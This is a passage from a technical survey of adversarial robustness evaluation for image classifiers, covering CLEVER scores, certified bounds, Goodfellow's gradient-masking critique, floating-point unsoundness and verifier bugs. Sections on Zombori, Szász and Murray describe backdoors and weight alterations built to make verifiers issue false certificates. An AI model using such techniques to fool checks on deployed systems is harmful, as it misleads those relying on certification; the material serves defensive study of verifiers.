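Researchers call a robustness measure attack-agnostic if they can compute it without running an attack. Boopathy and colleagues use the term for certified bounds, which are proven, while Weng and colleagues use it for CLEVER, which is an estimate. An attack-agnostic figure is therefore guaranteed to hold against untried attacks only if there is a proof that it is a lower bound and the proof covers those attacks.

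| Result | Computed without an attack? | Proved lower bound? | Attacks it rules out within its radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert radius, smallest over all rival classes | Yes | Yes | All |
| CNN-Cert radius for one rival class | Yes | Yes, for that class | Those aimed at that class |
| Exact solver that starts from an attack's result | No | Yes | All |
| CLEVER score | Yes | No | None |
| Size of perturbation found by an attack | No | No | None |

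A valid proof can make use of an attack. In experiments by Carlini, Katz and colleagues, the exact solver Reluplex started from perturbations that the Carlini-Wagner attack had found, and its lower bounds still hold against every other attack on the same target.

A proof can also cover only some of the attacks in the threat model. Each of CNN-Cert's published radii applies to one random target class, so an attack that aims at a different class might succeed within that radius.

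A method that avoids attacks does not necessarily give a valid lower bound. Weng and colleagues tested an older estimator that measures slopes between pairs of random points. For a seven-layer MNIST network, it estimated that reaching the least likely class needed an average ℓ2 distortion of 9.9, but the Carlini-Wagner attack had succeeded with an average of 2.4.

### How CLEVER works

CLEVER is short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. For one rival class, the score is

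min( margin at the original image / L, R ),

where R is a chosen radius and L is the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the margin can change anywhere in the ball of radius R. For a differentiable network, L is the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient in the ball, and Weng and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks. The reasoning is the same as for the global Lipschitz bounds described earlier, except that L limits the rate of change only inside the ball, so the score needs the cap at R. The untargeted score is the smallest score over all rival classes.

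With the exact L, this formula gives a proved lower bound. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, L is 2 for the ℓ∞ norm, so the formula gives 0.5, which is the exact minimum distortion. Fast-Lip's looser limit of 3 on L gave only 1/3.

Dividing by L shifts the hard part of the problem to finding L. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves strong limits on how well any efficient algorithm can approximate Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks in the worst case.

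CLEVER estimates L by sampling. It picks 1,024 random points in the ball, computes the gradient norm at each, and keeps the largest. It repeats this 500 times, for a total of 512,000 gradients per image and target class. The largest gradient norm in a sample cannot exceed L, so using it directly would tend to make the score too high. Weng and colleagues therefore extrapolate beyond the sample using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

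The central theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws from a distribution. If this maximum, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as n grows, the limit belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint, and gradient norms have one because they cannot exceed L. CLEVER therefore fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and uses the fitted upper endpoint to estimate L.

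CLEVER needs only gradients and does not search for an adversarial example, so it works on very large networks. Weng and colleagues applied it to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Each batch took 8.9 seconds on one graphics processor, and all 500 took about 74 minutes, but they found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough. In 2018, no method could certify a useful radius for a network of that size, so the alternative to an estimate like CLEVER was an attack.

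### How good the estimate is

The main support for the extrapolation is a statistical test of whether the maxima fit a reverse Weibull distribution. At the 5% significance level, the test did not reject the fit for 93% to 100% of images, depending on the network. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test was probably made lenient by comparing the data with a curve fitted to the same data. A well-calibrated test would reject about 5% of images by chance even if the fit were exactly right, but on most networks this one rejected 1% or fewer.

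Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks. A ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so its gradient norm can take only finitely many values, as Weng and colleagues show for one hidden layer. With enough samples, the maximum would equal the largest of these values every time, and there would be no smooth limiting distribution. A large network has so many pieces that the values may look continuous in practice, but then the method relies on this approximation rather than on the theorem.

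A further problem is that in high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. In 784 dimensions, a ball with 97% of the radius contains only 0.97⁷⁸⁴ of the volume, or about 4 parts in 100 billion. If the points are uniformly distributed, as the method specifies, half a million of them will almost certainly all lie in the outer 3%. With R = 5, the value in the experiments, every ℓ2 sample is then at least 4.85 from the original MNIST image, whereas attacks with random targets moved the image only about 2 on average. The estimate therefore depends on gradients well beyond the nearest adversarial example, where the network may change faster or slower than it does close to the image.

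When the estimate of L is too low, the score is too high, and this happened in some of Weng and colleagues' own results. For 15% to 25% of images on Inception-v3, depending on the target class, the ℓ2 score was larger than the distortion at which the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. On MobileNet and ResNet-50, this happened for at most 4% of images. In the ℓ∞ norm, no score on these three networks exceeded an attack result.

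Some average scores are also larger than the attack's average distortion, which is impossible for a true lower bound. On an MNIST network with a bounded version of the ReLU, the ℓ2 score for the least likely class averaged 3.312, while the attack's distortion on the same images and targets averaged 2.349. On a small CIFAR-10 network with a single hidden layer, the score for the easiest target class averaged 0.599 and the attack's distortion averaged 0.262. The CIFAR-10 result may be a mistake in the experiment, because that network's scores barely differ between easy and hard targets, while the attack distortions differ by a factor of four.

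Comparisons with proved values of L are more favourable. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) ran CLEVER's estimator alongside a validated method and found estimates of L about 1% too low on average, which would make the scores about 1% too high. There were outliers, though. For one network with 3,000 neurons, the estimate was about 127 at one point in training and below 4 at all the others. The validated method showed that the 127 was wrong, which CLEVER alone could not have revealed. An overestimate of L makes the score too low, so it errs on the safe side. *LipBaB* (2021), which describes a way to compute L exactly, classes CLEVER as a heuristic.

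### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018) argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER has the same flaw as the attacks it was meant to replace, and summarized his argument as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an undefended network. The function rounds each pixel up to a multiple of 1/c, h(x) = ceil(cx)/c. With c = 255, this only reduces the image to 8-bit precision, which barely changes the network's predictions or adversarial examples. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, so the estimate of L is zero and the score rises to its cap, R.

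For example, in the two-input network with a staircase of 0.2 steps, any x1 slightly above 0.4 becomes 0.6, which raises the rival's score to 1.2 and changes the class. The minimum distortion is therefore 0.4, slightly less than the 0.5 without the staircase. With R = 5, CLEVER would return 5.

CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase is not one because its output jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up a fraction p of each pixel's range, a random image of 784 pixels touches at least one ramp with probability about 784p. At p = 10⁻¹¹, the chance that any of CLEVER's 512,000 samples touches a ramp is about 0.4%. The true L is enormous, so the exact formula would give a tiny but valid radius. But CLEVER's samples almost always miss the ramps, so it underestimates L and gives the largest radius it can.

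Ramps that narrow are finer than the spacing of 32-bit numbers near 1, so on a computer they would turn back into jumps. Goodfellow points out more generally that rounding makes every non-constant function on a digital computer change in small jumps, so no real program strictly satisfies CLEVER's assumptions. This is usually harmless, but a saturated unit can have its gradient rounded to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when that happens, so a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

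### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by treating the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1 when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues used the same trick to attack defences that had no useful derivative. With this change, CLEVER picks a random point x, computes the rounded image h(x), and takes the gradient of the original network at h(x).

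They also say that CLEVER is a white-box tool for a network's designers, who know about any such step and can allow for it. It works on the scores before the softmax, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it. Its random samples are also likely to fall outside any masking confined to a small region around the image.

They tested the method on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, using 100 images. One transformation reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other was JPEG compression. The table gives the average ℓ2 scores and the average distortion that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on the same images.

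| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, whereas without the correction the 3-bit version would have scored the maximum. This answers the staircase example in practice, because a designer who knows that a network masks its gradients, and who has a good substitute for the masking step, can prevent the masking from inflating the CLEVER score.

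But the corrected score no longer describes the system in use, because it estimates how fast the original network changes, while an attacker faces the network and the rounding together. In the two-input example, the corrected estimate of L is 2 and the score is 0.5, although the minimum distortion with the staircase is 0.4. So the corrected score is not a lower bound, even with no sampling error. Coarser rounding makes this worse. With 3-bit colour, lowering a pixel from 32 to 31 changes the network's input by 32 levels.

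The reply also describes Goodfellow's concern as one about black-box attacks, which estimate gradients by comparing outputs at nearby points. His main example doesn't depend on estimated gradients, because the exact gradient of a staircase is also zero. The reply doesn't address masking that the designer doesn't know about, either. Networks can learn to mask their gradients during training, as the CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples did, in which case there is no separate step to replace. The reply also doesn't answer Goodfellow's basic objection, since it still calls the score an estimated lower bound.

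The same paper introduces a second version of CLEVER for smooth networks, which also accounts for how fast the gradient changes. On a CIFAR-10 network with tanh activations, this version gave the higher score on 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but on only 24% when the target was a random class. Keeping the larger score for each image would be risky, because both scores are estimates and choosing the larger tends to select overestimates. A user can safely keep the larger of two proved bounds, such as those from CNN-Cert's two choices of slope.

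### CLEVER on CNN-Cert's networks

Boopathy and colleagues list CLEVER scores in a column headed "uncertified". On several of their MNIST networks, the average score is higher than the average distortion found by an attack.

| Network | Norm | CNN-Cert | Attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2 | ℓ∞ | 0.0197 | 0.0348 | 0.0385 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.0739 | 0.2892 | 0.7046 |
| ResNet-3 | ℓ∞ | 0.0202 | 0.0423 | 0.0501 |
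| | ℓ2 | 0.0809 | 0.3884 | 1.0704 |
| LeNet-style, without pooling | ℓ∞ | 0.0273 | 0.1240 | 0.1261 |

Suppose both columns use the same images and target classes. If every CLEVER score were a valid lower bound, each would be at most the minimum distortion for its image, and so at most the distortion the attack found. The average score would then be no higher than the attack's average. It is higher in each row, so at least one score in each row must exceed the true minimum distortion. For ResNet-2 in the ℓ2 norm, the average score is at least 2.4 times the average minimum distortion, and the ratio is larger if the attack was not optimal.

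Boopathy and colleagues state that they evaluated all methods on ten random images and targets, which suggests but doesn't establish that the methods were tested on the same ones. Leaving images on which the attack failed out of an average would also make the comparison invalid. But the conclusion that CLEVER can exceed the minimum distortion doesn't depend on this table, because Weng and colleagues found it on individual images, using the same images and targets across methods. The residual networks matter because they are ordinary ReLU networks with no staircase or other deliberate masking.

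CLEVER can still be informative. On the small MNIST network for which Reluplex found an average minimum distortion of 0.0830, the average CLEVER score was 0.0526, which is below the exact average, as a lower bound should be, and closer to it than CNN-Cert's 0.0371. Weng and colleagues suggest using the score to check an attack, since a large gap between the score and the distortion the attack finds may mean that a stronger attack exists. A small gap is less reassuring, because masked gradients raise both figures and can make them agree on a value that is far too high.

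### The argument for certified bounds

Boopathy and colleagues contrast two ways of evaluating robustness. A game-based evaluation runs a set of attacks that the evaluator has chosen and measures how well the network withstands them. A verification-based evaluation proves that no perturbation in the threat model changes the prediction. Their case for verification can be set out in four steps:

1. A security claim covers every perturbation that the threat model allows.
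2. An attack tests only some of these perturbations.
3. A sound lower bound covers all of them up to its radius.
4. Therefore, no later attack within that radius can overturn the bound.

Whether a claim has to cover every perturbation depends on what produces them. If the source is random camera noise, the user needs a failure rate measured on random samples. But an attacker looks for the worst case, which random samples rarely contain. They can only use a perturbation they can find, so one that no feasible search could find is arguably no threat. Cryptography accepts the assumption that no feasible search will succeed, usually after many years of failed attempts to break a scheme. Defences for image classifiers have a record of being broken, so there is much less reason to be confident that today's failed searches will keep failing.

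An attack tests only some of the perturbations in the ball. A PGD run with ten restarts of 100 steps examines about 1,000 images, a tiny share of the total. A failed attack would also rule out adversarial examples near those images if we had a proved Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the network's scores can change. But using such a bound would already be certification.

The third step assumes that the proof is correct and that it describes the network actually in use. The next section examines both assumptions. If they hold, the conclusion follows by definition, because a successful attack inside the certified radius would be a perturbation that the proof has shown not to exist.

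Better attacks can therefore only lower an upper estimate of robustness, sometimes drastically, as with the robust accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All, while better verifiers can only raise a certified bound. Someone who relies on a failed attack may later learn that the network is less robust than the result suggested, which cannot happen with a certified radius.

Attacks have the advantage when the goal is to show that a network is vulnerable. A successful attack proves it, while a small certified radius is no evidence because the verifier may be loose. The argument also doesn't show that certified networks are robust in any useful sense. CNN-Cert's bound on Tiny ImageNet, for example, is sound, so no later attack can invalidate it, but the radius it certifies is tiny.

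### If strong attacks are nearly exact

One objection to preferring certified bounds is that attacks usually come much closer to the minimum distortion. In the earlier comparisons with exact solvers, good attacks were usually within a few per cent of it on average, while CNN-Cert's bound was less than half of it.

For many purposes, such as getting the best guess at the minimum distortion of an ordinary small network, the attack result is the better choice. Subtracting 10% from it to allow for the usual error would give an estimate of a lower bound, as a CLEVER score does. That estimate would be correct for most images and wrong for some, and the calculation would not show which.

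We also know that those attacks were nearly exact only because an exact solver checked them. Applying the same error rate to a network that no solver can handle is an extrapolation, and it can fail badly when a defence masks gradients. The objection does refute the idea that certified bounds measure robustness more accurately than attacks do, but it doesn't affect the argument above, which is about what a user can rely on when someone is trying to prove the figure wrong.

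### What official bodies say

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) accepts most of the premises. It describes a history of defences that were tested against weak attacks and then broken by stronger ones, and says that a defence should also be judged by how it copes with unforeseen attacks. It adds that many existing defences are empirical and have no provable guarantees.

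NIST names three kinds of defence that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. It does not conclude that users should insist on proofs, and adversarial training provides no certificate. NIST sees significant potential in formal verification but says that it scales poorly, requires a lot of computation and supports a limited range of operations. It compares this with avionics and cryptography, where formal methods have a long history but are so expensive that people use them mainly where regulations require it. NIST thinks that whether these methods become practical for neural networks will depend on business as well as technical considerations.

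NIST also defends testing because it can close off many routes of attack, so that attacking a system takes more effort than most attackers are willing or able to make. The argument for certified bounds leaves out this benefit. Deterring most attackers is a weaker aim than ruling out every perturbation, but it may be enough for some systems. For high-stakes uses, NIST suggests that organisations may need measures beyond adversarial testing.

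The international standard on formal methods for neural networks, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), states that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but that proving it takes formal analysis. The standard defines a stability criterion that must hold throughout a specified domain of inputs, not just for a set of examples. For an image classifier, that domain could be the ball around one image. A certified radius can show that such a criterion is met, but a CLEVER score or a failed attack cannot, because both rest on a sample of points.

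Even so, ISO/IEC presents formal methods as a complement to other methods, not a replacement. It explains how to use them but does not require them, and it acknowledges that they can be difficult to apply to large networks. A formal analysis may produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. ISO/IEC also warns that a guarantee about one test image does not extend to any other image in the dataset.

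For comparing networks, it requires that they perform the same task and that the criterion cover the same domain and prove the same objective. These conditions don't include the tightness of the verifier, so a loose verifier can meet all of them and still rank two networks wrongly, as the linear verifier did with Grad-NN and LP-NN.

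## Whether the proof covers the network that runs

A certified radius rules out every attack within it only if the proof is correct and applies to the network in use. The formulas behind CNN-Cert, CROWN and the exact solvers treat a network as a function on real numbers. But computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. This rounding can make a proof false for the network that runs, and so can a programming mistake in the verifier.

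### Rounding and the order of operations

Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits. Just above 2⁵³ it can represent only even numbers, so 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds down to 2⁵³. A computer working from left to right therefore finds that

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0.

If the computer subtracts first, it correctly gets 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1. The 32-bit format that most networks use keeps only 24 binary digits, so rounding loses the added 1 at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

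Each output of a convolution is a sum of many products, and the software decides the order in which to add them. Some libraries also use faster convolution algorithms that carry out different operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that rounding errors compound in these algorithms, so the scores depend on which optimisations the software uses. The same weights and image can therefore give slightly different scores on two machines.

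The verifier also rounds. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that a sound method has to account for rounding in both the network's execution and the verifier's own calculation.

Rounding in the network makes a certificate false only if the errors are larger than the margin that remains at the worst point in the ball. A loose bound usually leaves a large margin. In the earlier two-input network, linear relaxation certifies radii up to 1/3, where the true margin is still 1/3, millions of times larger than a typical 32-bit rounding error. Complete verifiers are the most vulnerable to rounding because they are exact and certify radii right up to the point where the margin shrinks to zero, which is 0.5 in this network.

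### Three demonstrations

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, the exact solver that Marro and Lombardi later used to measure attacks. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and, from each dataset, took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified as robust. They dimmed each image until it was only just certified as robust, found the point in the ball where the margin was smallest, and tried tiny random changes around that point. They repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution in the PyTorch library, for 320 cases in total.

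In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image inside the certified ball that the running network put in a different class. This happened in half of the 64 cases for the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but has more rounding error, and in 13% to 28% of cases for each of the other four implementations. Many of the searches that found no such image failed because the solver ran out of time before locating the worst point precisely, so the 82 cases do not measure how often certificates near the boundary are wrong.

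CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify images so close to the boundary of robustness. Jia and Rinard could also get a false certificate from CROWN, but only for a network they had designed themselves.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also let the attacker design the network, and produced a much larger error. They built a small network with a single input for which an adversarial example certainly existed, and varied its parameters in 8,500 ways. MIPVerify passes its problem to a general optimisation solver, which does its own rounding. With each of three solvers, it reported that no adversarial example existed for any of the 8,500 variants.

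They then hid this small network inside an MNIST classifier as a backdoor, which changes the prediction when a particular pattern appears in the image. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, 100% of test images were misclassified or had an adversarial example, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier.

A simple defence against this backdoor is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This left the accuracy at 98.11% but disturbed the cancellation that the backdoor relied on. In about half of the altered copies, the backdoor stopped working. In a copy where it still worked, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

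In the third result, Szász and colleagues proved in 2025 that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued network but unsound for the same network as deployed. More careful arithmetic in the solver would not have prevented this. Murray describes their networks as containing backdoors triggered by the execution environment, such as the order of summation or the precision, without any pattern in the image. The same file can then work correctly on one machine and switch classes on another. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues compared failed at least two of their tests.

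### Ordinary networks and networks built to deceive

How much rounding matters depends heavily on whether the certifier also trained the network. An authority that certifies networks submitted by others has reason to fear a planted backdoor, the case that worried Zombori and colleagues, while a company that certifies a network it trained itself has little reason to fear one.

Murray measured the difference with a certifier based on global Lipschitz bounds. The certifier computes in exact fractions and has been formally proved correct, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. The networks were fully connected classifiers for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, trained to have small Lipschitz constants.

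False certificates existed for these ordinary networks, but only at tiny ℓ2 radii, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009, which is not negligible, since changing one pixel by one grey level is a perturbation of 0.004. At the radii people use for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141), a PGD search found no certified test image with a misclassified neighbour.

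Murray then deliberately altered the weights. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. This time the search refuted 24 of those certificates, or 0.25%. It refuted 2.5% for the altered Fashion MNIST network and 7.9% for the CIFAR-10 one. The true shares may be higher, because the search can miss examples. The alteration had increased the rounding errors about a millionfold, and a certifier that assumes exact real arithmetic cannot detect the increase.

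The clean result for the ordinary networks shows only that an attack failed. For MNIST, most of this result is also proved, because a version of the certifier that accounts for rounding still certified 95.50% of test images, compared with 95.74% when rounding was ignored. For CIFAR-10, the figure fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, so the failed attack is the only evidence that more than half of the original certificates hold under rounding.

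These networks were fully connected, and nobody has repeated the measurement on CNN-Cert's networks. But CNN-Cert's bounds are loose enough that rounding is unlikely to invalidate most of its certificates.

### Mistakes in the verifier

Programming errors are harder to bound than rounding errors, because a single wrong line can invalidate any number of certificates. They are also hard to notice, because a wrong verdict that an image is robust looks right if no attack succeeds. At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proving every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. None of the other entrants could find a counterexample, and the results were later found to be unsound.

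Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made test problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the points that both AutoAttack and PGD missed, with PGD given 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. That left 206 hidden counterexamples, and a verifier that declares any of those instances robust must contain an error.

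Three well-known verifiers did:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when they split on activations, wrongly declared all ten instances robust on two networks with average pooling.
- The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly declared 29 of 30 instances robust on one network with tanh activations and two vision transformers.

Zhou and colleagues traced the first error to auto_LiRPA, which both programs use. Its code was written for pooling windows that never overlap, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence when they share code. The developers of auto_LiRPA have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's error is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

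PyRAT, another verifier, made no false claims on the networks it supported, and neither did the 2024 version of Marabou. Passing the benchmark does not prove that a verifier is correct, since its networks are small and use few types of layer. Wrong verdicts still occurred at VNN-COMP 2025.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) provides the opposite kind of problem, in which the network is robust by an algebraic guarantee. One of its convolutional networks contains pairs of channels that compute ReLU(s + b) and ReLU(s + c) from the same value s, with b larger than c. The first output is never smaller than the second, so a score that adds their differences to a starting value never falls below that value. A verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately does not account for this ordering. With b = 0.5, c = 0 and s between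 −1 and 1, interval bounds allow a difference of −1, although the true minimum is 0.

The right answer to each of these problems is "robust", so they test how much a verifier can prove. They also revealed several issues with numerical tolerances and one programming error in popular verifiers. For one family of problems, Troxell and colleagues compute the exact radius with a mixed-integer solver, so those answers are less certain than the ones that follow from algebra.

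Until 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers accepted counterexamples whose inputs broke the stated limits by a small amount, so one verifier could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, under which the input must satisfy the limits exactly and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the entrant still gets the points, but the result cannot count against a verifier that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but not necessarily correct, because the fixed software rounds too.

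### Adding the rounding to the bound

The most direct remedy is to make the bounds slightly wider than the formulas require. With outward rounding, a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the exact one. This accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic. To cover the network's rounding as well, the verifier must widen the bounds further by the largest error that rounding could cause.

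For a sum of n products, a standard limit on the rounding error is roughly n·u times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻¹¹ in 16-bit. For a sum over all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, n·u is about 0.0002 at 32 bits. At 16 bits it is 1.5, so the limit is too loose to be useful.

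Murray's method puts all of the network's rounding into a single term. It certifies an image if, for every rival class,

margin > L·ε + E,

where L limits how fast the margin can change, ε is the radius, and E limits how far rounding can move the margin, both at the image and anywhere in the ball. A larger Lipschitz constant could not do the work of E, because rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical.

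The table compares this method's certified accuracy on the full test sets with that of DeepPoly, whose software also accounts for rounding. The networks run in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Network | Lipschitz, no rounding | Lipschitz, with rounding | DeepPoly, no rounding | DeepPoly, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
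| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters. The first method certifies an ℓ2 ball and DeepPoly a smaller ℓ∞ box, so the fair comparison is between the two columns for the same method. DeepPoly adds an allowance for rounding at every product, and these allowances grow from layer to layer. The last column favors DeepPoly because Murray counted only part of the rounding. DeepPoly's 32-bit mode certified 90.46% on MNIST and at most 0.02% on the other four.

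Measuring the network's rounding errors in double precision before deployment recovers some of the lost certificates and raises the Lipschitz method's CIFAR-10 figure from 16.96% to 27.52%. Certifying an image takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. If the network itself runs in double precision, neither method loses any certificates by accounting for rounding.

So far Murray's program handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Jia and Rinard pointed out in 2020 that outward rounding is more complicated for convolutional networks, because a guarantee derived for ordinary sums may not hold if the software switches to the Winograd algorithm or a less precise number format. They suggest that every such verifier state which implementations its results cover. PyRAT, which came third at VNN-COMP 2026, accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Its developers make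 no such claim for graphics processors, which it uses for large networks.

### Changing the network's arithmetic

Another approach is to keep rounding errors from accumulating by running the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where every weight is a multiple of one step size and every activation a multiple of another. Their products, and any sums of those products, are then multiples of the two step sizes multiplied together. If both steps are 1/16, every exact result is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the total rounding error stays below half that spacing, rounding to the nearest multiple removes it, and the verifier and the network agree exactly.

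However, the network has to be trained in this form, and coarse steps limit what it can represent. Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for such networks than for ordinary ones. Binarised networks are the extreme case, with weights and activations that take only two values. Sound and complete verifiers for them already existed in 2020.

Fixing the order of operations is a weaker measure. The network then gives the same scores every time for the same input, which removes the kind of trigger that Szász and colleagues used, provided the verifier analyses that same order. The scores still differ from the real-valued ones, so the proof must still allow for rounding. *TAO* (2025) describes the slowdown and engineering work that come with libraries enforcing reproducible operations as non-trivial. Without a fixed order, a parallel sum can be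 computed in exponentially many ways, and Zombori and colleagues point out that a reliable verdict has to hold for all of them.

### Proofs that a separate program checks

A verifier can also output its proof for a much simpler program to check. For the two-input network at a radius of 0.4, branch and bound needed three final cases. The proof would list these cases and, for each, the inequalities showing that the margin is positive. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that the sums are right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the proof, or on whether its search contained errors.

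The drawback is that a long search produces a long proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes facts that the verifier derived during the search but did not need. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) outlines a way to shorten proofs further by proving the property for a simplified network, then proving separately that the simplification covers the original.

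A checked proof protects against bugs and against solver errors like those that caused wrong results in MIPVerify, if the checker's own arithmetic is reliable. But a proof about the real-valued network does not by itself apply to the network that runs. For example, the certifier whose certificates Murray refuted was formally verified and used exact arithmetic.

Developers usually export a trained network to another file format and verify the exported copy, which may treat details such as the padding at an image's border differently from the original. To close this gap, *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the network inside Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so that the running program and the theorem refer to the same definition. Outside solvers can supply bounds, but Lean accepts them only after redoing the calculation.

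Checking in Lean currently gives weaker results. On 30 MNIST problems, α-CROWN running outside Lean reported 13 as safe in about 8 seconds, while the methods that Lean checked proved 6 and took 14 to 23 seconds. Even those 6 depend on Lean's fast floating-point numbers, whose rounding Lean's proof checker cannot examine. TorchLean also includes an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but one step in designing a neural controller took 1,212 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. George and colleagues state that they still assume the code for graphics processors is correct.

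Others verify parts of the verifier itself. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for VERAPAK, which divides the input region into pieces and passes them to interchangeable subroutines. The proof covers a model of the dividing step, but not the subroutines that judge each piece. Murray's certifier has a similar gap. The proof assistant Rocq has checked all the theorems behind it, but the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that do the calculation have only been audited and tested.

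## What a certified radius leaves out

Even a correct proof about the right network shows only that no change within a certain distance of one particular image alters the predicted class. Someone evaluating a classifier usually also needs to know whether that class is right and how the classifier handles other kinds of change and untested images.

### A harmless change outside the ball

A certified bound depends on the threat model, though not on any particular attack. Few people would notice if a handwritten 1, drawn as a white stroke two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall on a black background, moved one pixel to the right. But one column of 20 pixels would turn from white to black and another from black to white, so 40 pixels would change by the largest possible amount. The table compares the size of this change with CNN-Cert's average results for the four-layer MNIST network.

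| Norm | Size of the one-pixel shift | Certified radius | Attack's upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.0491 | 0.1488 |
| ℓ2 | 6.3 | 0.1793 | 3.14 |
| ℓ1 | 40 | 0.3363 | 14.5 |

The one-pixel shift is 20 to 119 times the certified radius. Tighter bounds would not close this gap, because in every norm attacks changed the class with perturbations that were, on average, less than half the size of the shift. The problem is worse in the ℓ∞ norm, where a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so only a classifier that assigns every image the same class could be certified at that radius. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the one-pixel shift as an example of how poorly ℓp norms measure what people notice.

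### Attackers who ignore the ball

Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make imperceptible changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers won't mind if the picture is cropped or filmed from a television screen. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. The most common example in the literature is a stop sign with subtle markings that mislead a self-driving car, but an attacker could more easily knock the sign over.

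Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They reduced its accuracy to 0% by altering only background pixels, which left the digit legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassification. This took a median of six tries and required no access to the network's weights.

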